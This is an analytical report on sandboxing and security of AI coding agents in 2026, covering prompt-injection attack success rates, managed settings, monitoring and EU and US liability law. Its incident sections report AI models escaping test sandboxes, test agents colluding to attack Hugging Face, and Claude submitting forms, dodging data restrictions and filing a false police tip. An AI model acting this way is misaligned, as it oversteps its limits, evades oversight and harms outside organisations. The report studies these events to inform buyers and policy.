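If sandboxes spread because they let agents work with less supervision, vendors' announcements should emphasise that benefit. Cursor's did so most clearly. In 2025, the company presented its sandbox mainly as more convenient, writing that it "maintains the existing level of security" while "decreasing the number of interactions" a task required. In May 2026, it promised that *Auto-review Run Mode* would let the agent "work for longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution".

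Anthropic gave convenience and safety more equal weight. In October 2025, it wrote that the sandbox let Claude Code "run more independently within defined limits" and explained how the sandbox would stop a hijacked agent from stealing files. OpenAI also combines the two when it describes Codex's sandboxed setting as the "lower-risk local automation preset".

GitHub put more emphasis on control. In June 2026, it wrote that developers and companies needed "stronger guarantees around security, isolation, and control" as Copilot took more actions. Its October announcement listed five benefits. The first four concerned limits on what the agent could reach and rules that employers could enforce, and only the last mentioned "more autonomous agent workflows". GitHub sells to many large companies, whose security staff may have to approve an agent before developers can use it. These companies may need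 limits on an agent before they can let it work autonomously.

The announcements therefore support the claim, though more strongly for Cursor than for GitHub. But they are advertisements, so they show what vendors thought would appeal to customers rather than why customers used the feature. Figures on how many developers turn on an optional sandbox would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published any.

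The larger problem with the claim is that a developer who wants autonomy doesn't need a sandbox. Skipping permission checks is free, removes more prompts and doesn't interfere with other tools. Some developers evidently chose to do this, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with the checks off. Others wanted autonomy but worried about damage to their own files or their employer's systems. The payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

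Vendors probably had to replace approval prompts to give agents more autonomy, but that doesn't explain why they should choose a sandbox over a classifier. In the earlier example with invented figures, a buyer who valued only the time saved would pick the cheaper barrier, even if it was weaker. A classifier isn't necessarily a poor barrier, as the 89% result shows, but a developer can't judge how well it works from the time it saves. So the vendor, the employer or an unusually careful developer has to decide whether a hard boundary is worth the trouble.

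### Shared and independent sandboxes

Anthropic published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it and other developers can reuse it instead of building one from scratch. According to Anthropic, the same software can also sandbox a whole program, such as Claude Code, including the parts that the built-in sandbox doesn't cover.

Users can also add a sandbox without waiting for the vendor, which they couldn't do with site isolation because it had to be part of the browser's engine. Any program that runs commands can run inside a virtual machine or a container, which has its own files and tools but shares the computer's kernel. Docker, best known for its container software, released an experimental sandbox that supported Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

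Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that the built-in sandboxes isolate too little. When a sandbox contains only the agent's own process, the agent keeps needing access to the real computer to install packages or run code. Docker instead gives the agent a separate container where it can do these things freely. Docker has a product to sell, but the problems with Claude Code's and Cursor's sandboxes suggest that the argument has merit. But developers have to bring their tools and settings into the container, and many won't bother.

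Docker's product is also some of the clearest evidence that isolation and autonomy go together. It runs Cursor by default in what Docker calls "YOLO mode", so the agent doesn't stop for approval. This makes sense if the container protects everything outside it and holds nothing valuable itself. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container without Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

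Microsoft's version is Microsoft eXecution Container, or MXC. A developer writes one set of rules about files and networks, and MXC translates them into the controls that Windows, macOS or Linux provides. It can use anything from a light process sandbox to a full virtual machine, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. Copilot's local sandbox uses MXC, and Microsoft released the code under a licence that lets competitors use it.

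The translation can't make sandboxes equally strong on every operating system. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* warns that its limits on which sites a command can reach are weaker on Windows than on macOS and Linux. MXC could still help most on Windows, where Claude Code and Cursor have no sandbox of their own and OpenAI had to design one.

OpenAI may already be moving in this direction. Changes to Codex's public code in September 2026 mention MXC as a sandbox for Windows, according to Navigara, a site that tracks software projects. The changes include tests and network settings, which suggests serious work but doesn't show that ordinary users have the sandbox. If OpenAI adopts MXC, Codex could benefit from Microsoft's improvements much as Edge benefited from Google's work on site isolation, but a flaw in MXC could then affect both Codex and Copilot.

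## What buyers of coding agents can check and require in 2026

A company that buys a coding agent for its staff can turn on a sandbox that its own developers would have left off, or refuse to buy an agent without one. Either way, it has to judge how good the protection is. Vendors offer attack success rates, descriptions of their sandboxes, published code, audit reports and outside tests as evidence. A buyer can check some of this in an afternoon. Attack success rates are among the easiest to misread, even though they look like the most precise evidence.

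### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. It reported a rate of 5–6% when attackers had 100 adaptive attempts, meaning they could learn from each failure and change the next attempt.

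The 0.1% figure means that about one attempt in 1,000 works. The 5–6% figure is the chance that an attacker who keeps trying gets through at least once. If every attempt had its own 0.1% chance, all 100 would fail with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 90.5%. The attacker would succeed at least once in the remaining cases:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The reported figure is lower, which rounding alone could explain. A single-attempt rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 attempts.

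Attempts against the same target also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In 92 of them no attack ever works, and in the other eight each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success. The average single-attempt success rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on every scenario the attacker will have beaten only about 5.7 of them. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts will beat more.

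Rounding can't explain the gap for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly against some targets, but more than a third of targets resisted all 100 attempts.

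An attack with a low single-attempt success rate can still claim many victims if it reaches enough companies. If an attacker plants the same text where agents at 1,000 companies will each read it once, a 0.1% rate means about one success. The rate also doesn't measure what the agent could access after a successful attack. An agent with a 1% rate and no access to any keys may be safer than one with a 0.1% rate and the password to a live database.

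#### The attacker matters as much as the model

OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with human testers and with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. A vendor that used only human testers could have published a much lower attack success rate for the same model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its September report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1, contains an even clearer example. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column shows the results with an added scanner, which Anthropic uses in many of its products to look for injected instructions.

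| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A buyer going by results against the older attacker would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, but results against the stronger attacker reversed that ranking. Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast, because that attacker trained on the same scenarios it was scored on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

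The model's name can also mislead buyers. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possible hacking, the request may go to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic was right to include this substitution in the test because customers get it too, but few buyers would expect Fable 5.1 to be most vulnerable when a different model answers.

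A vendor with weak security can still report a low attack success rate by using old attacks, allowing one attempt, or publishing only the setting in which its product does best. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When the same model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic published both results, but a less candid company could have published only the first.

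### Can buyers compare the latest figures?

Anthropic's system card compares several companies' models on one benchmark. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with model makers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Opus 5 in 4.8%. They had succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and in between 24% and 53% against most others.

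Even this comparison didn't test all models under the same conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their methods to those models. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the ranking incomplete.

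OpenAI reports its results as robustness, so a higher number is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored the model at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. A direct attack arrives in the conversation, while an indirect one arrives in a file, web page or tool result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. Coding agents read a lot of material written by strangers, so buyers should look mainly at the indirect score.

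A robustness of 97.13% suggests that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked, but comparing that with Anthropic's 0.1% isn't useful because the attacks were different. The companies have also tested different things. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks on connectors to other software, while Anthropic had tested four settings against an attacker that adapted.

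PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, ran the *FrontierBreach* comparison. It benefits when customers worry about attacks, but it has no model of its own to promote. PromptArmor hid attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds.

| Source | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, rising to 1.0% after 15 attempts | Gray Swan's benchmark |
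| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, rising to 4.8% after 15 attempts | Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | About 2.9% | OpenAI's indirect attacks |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | Office tasks, five attempts |
| PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | Office tasks, five attempts |
| PromptArmor | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | Office tasks, five attempts |
| PromptArmor | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Office tasks, five attempts |

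Google's models led PromptArmor's ranking, but Anthropic's led Gray Swan's. Opus 5, which was in both tests, had an attack success rate of 10.0% with five attempts in PromptArmor's and 4.8% with 15 in Gray Swan's, so PromptArmor's attacks were probably harder to resist. In PromptArmor's test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were both far more robust than Grok 4.5, but their margins of error overlap, so it's unclear which of the two is more robust. Buyers can use these figures to avoid the worst models, but not to choose among the best.

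The figures are also for models, not the tools that companies buy. Copilot and Cursor let customers choose among models from several companies, so one developer's agent may be much easier to fool than a colleague's, even if both use the same product and sandbox.

### Documents, code and outside tests

Buyers can learn more about a sandbox from good documentation than from a rate. Simon Willison complained that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, though he made an exception for Anthropic's account of its own products (Willison, 2026). A vendor with a weak product risks nothing by writing that its agent "runs in a secure sandbox." But if it writes that commands can't read a certain folder or reach a certain site, customers can soon discover a false claim by telling the agent to try.

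Passing such a test doesn't prove that the sandbox would stop a skilled attacker, or even a capable model. While testing Fable 5.1 before its release, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it shows that a flaw can go unnoticed through one round of expert testing.

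Published code lets specialists look for such holes, and Anthropic gave this as a benefit of releasing Claude Code's sandbox. A vendor would find it hard to fake a protection in code that anyone can read, but it can publish code that nobody has examined, or publish only its strongest component. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a project, and Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking the user about trust. Someone who had audited only the sandbox could easily have missed this flaw.

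A SOC 2 audit report can help a customer judge how well a vendor protects the code customers send it, but the auditor may never have tried to attack the agent. A vendor with weak security can also look for an undemanding auditor.

#### A perfect score, and a later attack

Outside tests of the finished product are the most relevant evidence for buyers. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode that used 72 prompt injection scenarios the company hadn't seen. The testers ran each scenario ten times against each model, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

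Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the attempts may not be independent. If all ten runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test amounts to about 72 separate trials. Zero successes in 72 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, although attackers will try to find different ones.

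Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode in late August that worked in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger noted that his samples were small. His result doesn't contradict the commissioned test, since one new attack can work most of the time even if 72 others never do.

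A weak vendor could pay for an easy test, or pay for several and publish the best result. Browser makers had already shown that two honest studies could each favour the company that paid for it. Buyers should therefore give more weight to researchers like Rehberger, whom the vendor didn't choose and who build their reputations by breaking products. His attack proved within a few runs that auto mode could fail. Failed attacks, however many, can't prove that it won't. Even after about 6,000 attempts to trick one email assistant had failed, Willison (2026) advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

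### How an employer can require a sandbox

A company that wants a hard boundary can impose one through managed settings. In GitHub's Copilot, for example, the sandbox is off unless a developer or employer turns it on. An administrator writes a settings file, which Copilot downloads when a developer signs in and refreshes every hour. This file overrides the developer's own settings files, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

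Turning the sandbox on takes one line, but making it compulsory takes three. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* explains what each does.

| Setting | Effect | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| "enabled" set to true | Turns on the sandbox and stops developers from disabling it in their own settings | Each developer decides |
| "allowBypass" set to false | Stops commands from running outside the sandbox | A developer can approve exceptions, or turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session |
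| "failIfUnavailable" set to true | Stops the agent if the computer can't enforce the sandbox | On some unsupported computers, Copilot may ignore the requirement |

An administrator who sets only the first gets much less protection than it seems. A developer whose command has just failed sees a prompt offering a way around the failure, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people don't read prompts carefully.

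Even the strictest version doesn't cover all activity. The rules apply only to certain kinds of session in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and connectors on someone else's server run outside the local sandbox. If the company lets a team set its own sandbox rules, those rules replace the company's entire set, so a team that wants to change one rule has to copy all the others to keep them.

GitHub built these controls quickly. In June 2026 it let administrators stop developers from switching off approval prompts, which GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) calls its first governance feature of this kind. By early August it had made managed settings generally available, extended them to more versions of Copilot and added the team exceptions. When it announced support for the Copilot app and cloud agent, GitHub (2026) told administrators that "any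 client that sits outside your policy is a gap". Companies were probably asking for these controls, since individual developers have no use for settings they can't change.

#### Why GitHub added a validator

A managed setting works only if the program can read it. Copilot's settings file uses JSON, so one missing comma can make the whole file unreadable. A setting with a misspelled name may do nothing. On 25 September 2026 GitHub added a validator for the file because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", as quoted in Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*.

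This kind of failure is dangerous because nobody has a reason to notice it. If a sandbox silently fails to start, everything still works for developers, perhaps better than before, while the administrator believes the company is protected. Copilot guards against some of these mistakes. For example, its command-line version bans skipping approval prompts even if an administrator enters an unrecognised value for that setting.

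The validator can confirm that a file is well formed, but not that every laptop has loaded it. Convective, a consultancy that sells help with such systems, recommends starting a new session after every change and checking which rules the agent has loaded. The administrator should then have the agent try to open a forbidden folder, contact a blocked site and use a credential it shouldn't have. Convective suggests keeping these attempts in a script, because an update to the tool can stop a rule from working without warning.

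#### Controls that cost more

Every Copilot subscription includes the sandbox, but GitHub enforces an employer's central settings only for people with a Copilot Business or Enterprise licence (GitHub 2026). Companies can also install the settings through the software that manages their computers. According to GitHub (2026), the settings then apply however a developer signs in, which should cover someone who uses a personal account on a work laptop. Anthropic has a similar division in Claude Cowork, where enterprise administrators can limit which folders users may share with the agent.

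This pricing seems fairer than Microsoft's old charge for detailed email logs, since a developer on a cheap Copilot plan can turn on the same sandbox as a bank. A firm with five developers can also check each laptop by hand. Clients of small firms and freelancers may lose the most, because they have no assurance that anyone turned the sandbox on.

### Isolation against monitoring

People within the same large company don't always agree on what makes an agent secure. Many large companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity.

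The virtual machine that contained the agent also prevented monitoring software from inspecting the commands running inside it. The software detected only a single program. Some of the customers who cared most about security had rules that required them to monitor every computer, so stronger isolation could make the product harder for them to approve.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs after the fact, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Logs are particularly poor at revealing prompt injection. If hidden instructions make an agent send data through a connection it is allowed to use, the log records a successful, authorised request.

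Anthropic also reduced isolation in Claude Cowork by moving local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Some connectors also had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which connectors to allow, as they would with any other software.

Ordinary process sandboxes, like the ones in Copilot and Codex, should be easier to monitor because their commands run as normal programs on the computer. A company may reasonably prefer them for this, even though they are a weaker barrier. Copilot can also send a record of the agent's activity to a server the company chooses. By default, the record leaves out users' names, prompts and commands. Including them gives the company more evidence to investigate after an attack, but GitHub warns that the records may then contain source code and secrets, so the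 company has to protect the records too.

### What companies say and what they buy

Surveys suggest that companies care a good deal about security. VentureBeat surveyed 86 engineering teams, and 58% of those at organisations with at least 200 employees called security their biggest barrier to adopting AI coding tools. When judging particular tools, 65% prioritised output quality and accuracy, 45% security and compliance certifications, and 38% cost.

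VentureBeat concluded that compliance rules were eliminating the fastest tools from large companies, but its own ratings fit that conclusion poorly. It rated Copilot "medium" for security and "low" for flexibility in where a company could run it, yet 82% of large organisations used Copilot. It rated Windsurf, a rival, "high" for both, and credited it with a FedRAMP certification that it thought regulated customers needed. If security had decided which tools companies used, Windsurf should have done much better. Copilot's wide use is more likely explained by its high rating for working with other software, since many companies already kept their code on GitHub.

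The survey was also small, with only about 17 organisations that had more than a thousand employees. If those are the "large" ones, the 82% represents about 14 companies. The ratings also need some caution, because the article's text describes Claude Code as the only tool that warns users not to share secrets in a chat, while its results table lists that warning under Windsurf.

Larger figures from 2026 are better evidence of how many companies use AI coding tools than of why they chose them. OODA Loop's *AI Coding* cites a survey by the software security company Black Duck in which 97% of companies had adopted AI for coding. Other estimates are lower, but if most companies have bought these tools, security concerns have seldom prevented a purchase. They may still have delayed purchases or limited what the agents could do.

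The same article cites a GitLab report in which 91% of organisations used at least two AI coding tools and 54% used three or more. A company with three tools can easily drop one, which should give vendors more reason to satisfy its security team. But the company must also maintain three sets of managed settings, and a developer who finds one sandbox annoying may switch to a different agent.

In 2023 Samsung temporarily banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar services after engineers pasted in confidential code, and Apple restricted ChatGPT and Copilot. These companies feared that their code would leak to the vendor, which a sandbox on the developer's laptop wouldn't prevent. Clear public examples of a company leaving a coding agent because of a weak sandbox are much harder to find, perhaps partly because companies rarely announce which products their security teams have rejected.

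GitHub's work on managed settings may be better evidence of demand than any of these surveys, because GitHub had to commit engineers' time to it, while a respondent can name security as a priority without committing anything. These settings suggest that corporate buyers want control over their own staff's agents at least as much as they want a stronger barrier.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has made control part of its wider pitch. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that puts human control ahead of capability and of finishing a task. According to THE Journal, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised.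 He also thought an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Treating an agent as a risky insider is sound, since it runs with a developer's permissions. It also suits Microsoft, which already sells companies software for managing employees' accounts and computers. But buyers can't yet rely on the code of conduct, because Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Copilot also offers other companies' models, which Microsoft's code doesn't cover. For now, a customer can test the part about stopping an agent by starting a long task and trying to interrupt it.

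## Harm to outsiders, liability and regulation, 2024 to 2026

Managed settings let a company control its own staff's agents, but not anyone else's. In 2026, AI agents broke into one company's computers and acted without permission on other organisations' websites. AI companies were running these agents in tests or for their own work, so no customer had chosen them. European law will soon require more of vendors, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises and lawsuits.

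### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

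Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests, according to KQED. The attackers had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company later said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets.

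Neither company seems to have published an estimate of the losses, some of which fell on users. If 100,000 people each spent five minutes replacing a token, they lost more than 8,000 hours in total, about four years of full-time work for one person, but each person's loss was too small to sue over.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Fortune (2026) reported that the review found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some on US government websites. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real sites and worked around restrictions on data.

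In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave police a false tip about a homicide (*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, from the Indian news agency IANS, 2026). Fortune reported that Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A State Department spokesman said a test model had also submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026).

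Anthropic said the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". This may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

These incidents are weak evidence about the coding agents that companies buy. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's July incidents were running without their normal safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a customer who compares sandboxes before choosing Codex or Claude Code has almost no influence over how the vendor tests its next model.

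### Can competition make vendors careful?

Anthropic has long argued that AI companies can start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a demanding safety practice, customers and potential employees notice, and rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so rivalry may only partly explain why these companies adopted them.

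Events in 2026 also partly support the argument. Anthropic looked for incidents in its own tests because a rival had disclosed one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several changes Anthropic made within about a month of its July disclosure, including a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. Legislation rarely moves this fast. The European Union, for example, adopted its main law on software security in October 2024 and gave companies until December 2027 to meet most of it.

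However, both companies acted after the harm, and an incident can hurt a company's reputation only if people hear about it. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most a third of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed to information that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed in August.

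#### Why careful companies may still rush

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic. Careful development takes time and money, and may mean abandoning a product or losing the advantage of being first. Customers reward it only if they can recognise it and would suffer the harm themselves. Even if all the companies would prefer a slower, safer race, each may decide to rush.

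An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two vendors each decide whether to spend an extra month testing a new agent. The table gives one vendor's profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | $10 million | $5 million |
| Vendor rushes | $12 million | $8 million |

Each vendor earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and make $8 million each. They would have made $10 million each if both had tested.

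Now suppose a vendor that rushes expects to pay $4 million in compensation. Its profit from rushing falls to $8 million if the rival tests and $4 million if the rival rushes, so testing is better in both cases. Any expected payment above $3 million would be enough. But if only one rushed release in ten leads to a successful claim, those claims have to average more than $30 million. Hidden incidents and losses too small to sue over weaken the incentive to test.

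Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended joint safety research and more openness to outside oversight, and didn't conclude that regulation was the only answer. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted each other, shared the benefits, and had less to lose if a rival broke its word.

A defender of competition could also question the numbers in the table. If the extra month produces an agent that customers can leave alone for longer, testing may be a net benefit to the company, as Rust was to Android's developers. This seems plausible for a product's own sandbox, but less so for the isolation of a test laboratory, because customers see no difference in the product. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or paused some training, but Axios noted that "neither is stopping".

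### The case for leaving software alone

Hahn and Layne-Farrar argued for caution in *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, a mid-2000s article that Microsoft partly funded. They accepted that buyers often can't judge security and that some of the harm falls on others, but they doubted that these problems were large enough to justify broad regulation. Some kinds of attack were expensive and others seemed to be more of a nuisance, but it was often impossible to tell them apart from the available data.

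They thought businesses already had fairly strong reasons to protect themselves, and that the market was beginning to provide better information. Used-car buyers had gained warranties and a service that checks a car's history, so software buyers might get similar help if governments were patient. They preferred private ratings because these were more flexible and more likely to be worth their cost. But one of their examples, a laboratory that certified banking products, had approved only one product in its first three years.

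Their warning about liability has held up better. Many parties handle software, including programmers, the customer's technical staff and internet providers, and any of them can cause a breach. If one party has to pay for everything, the others may become careless. Their example was credit card holders, who have less reason to guard their card numbers if they don't have to pay for fraud. Hugging Face also had weaknesses of its own, which it fixed after the attack. A rule that made OpenAI pay for every loss, however poor the victim's security, could discourage other companies from making similar repairs.

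Better ratings help customers choose products, but Hugging Face's problem wasn't a poor choice of product. If a government waits to act, protection for outsiders still depends on somebody gaining a reason to provide it. However, Hahn and Layne-Farrar wanted governments to encourage the collection of better security data, and incident reporting is one way to do this.

### What European law will require

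#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Vendors have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act almost certainly covers a coding agent that a company sells for installation on a developer's computer, along with any services on the vendor's servers that the product needs for one of its functions. Those services should include the model behind an agent like Claude Code. The Act may not cover an agent that runs entirely in a web browser, and it doesn't cover most free open-source programs whose makers don't earn money from them. It applies only to products that vendors supply to the market, so it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal prototype.

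The Act requires covered products to have a "secure by default configuration" and, usually, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Vendors must also limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and reduce the damage an attack can cause. The Act doesn't mention sandboxes for coding agents. Each vendor must assess its product's risks and justify its protections. Most products don't need an outside assessment. Coding agents aren't on the lists of products subject to stricter procedures, though browsers are.

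Anthropic might therefore argue that auto mode is a secure default even with the sandbox off, but regulators would have some reason to be sceptical. Under the Act, products should reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixable. A strict reading of the Act could therefore make it hard to sell any coding agent. Regulators are more likely to accept some risk of prompt injection if the vendor limits its consequences, and a sandbox does this more dependably than a classifier.

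Under the reporting duty, a vendor that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. A successful prompt injection could qualify, but an agent that deletes the wrong branch because it misunderstood its user probably wouldn't count as an exploited flaw, since nobody attacked it. The reports may therefore omit many of the overeager actions in Anthropic's incident log.

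Vendors pay for the improvements and presumably pass some of the cost on to customers. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1 billion. That is enough to affect a product decision, but the fine goes to a government, and victims who want compensation have to use other laws.

#### The Product Liability Directive

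EU countries must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it online. A person can claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid liability.

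The directive covers coding agents but not most of the harm they are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A developer may therefore have a claim if an agent wipes the family photographs on a home computer, but an employer has no claim if it wipes a customer database. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive, and people whose private information leaks would normally need to rely on privacy law.

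Where the directive applies, it helps victims considerably. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, a vendor that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on defaults could therefore find it harder to defend a compensation claim. A vendor also can't reduce what it owes merely because an attacker exploited the defect, for example through prompt injection.

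The directive doesn't require any particular setting to be on by default, but a court may consider what safety people are entitled to expect. That standard could rise as more vendors turn on a sandbox by default, and if most do, a judge may more readily call an agent without one defective.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law and could have helped companies as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

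### Lawsuits and promises in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of either European law. In January 2026 it also stopped requiring suppliers to federal agencies to sign security attestations. The Hugging Face break-in revived official interest. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a group of 15 states wanted more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

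#### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state relies on two old legal ideas rather than a special AI law. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices, and that the company's conduct was a public nuisance because it endangered the community.

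These two claims match two of the market failures in the economics of security. A rule against deception protects customers who can't check a vendor's promises, and a nuisance claim can protect people who never bought anything from the vendor. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

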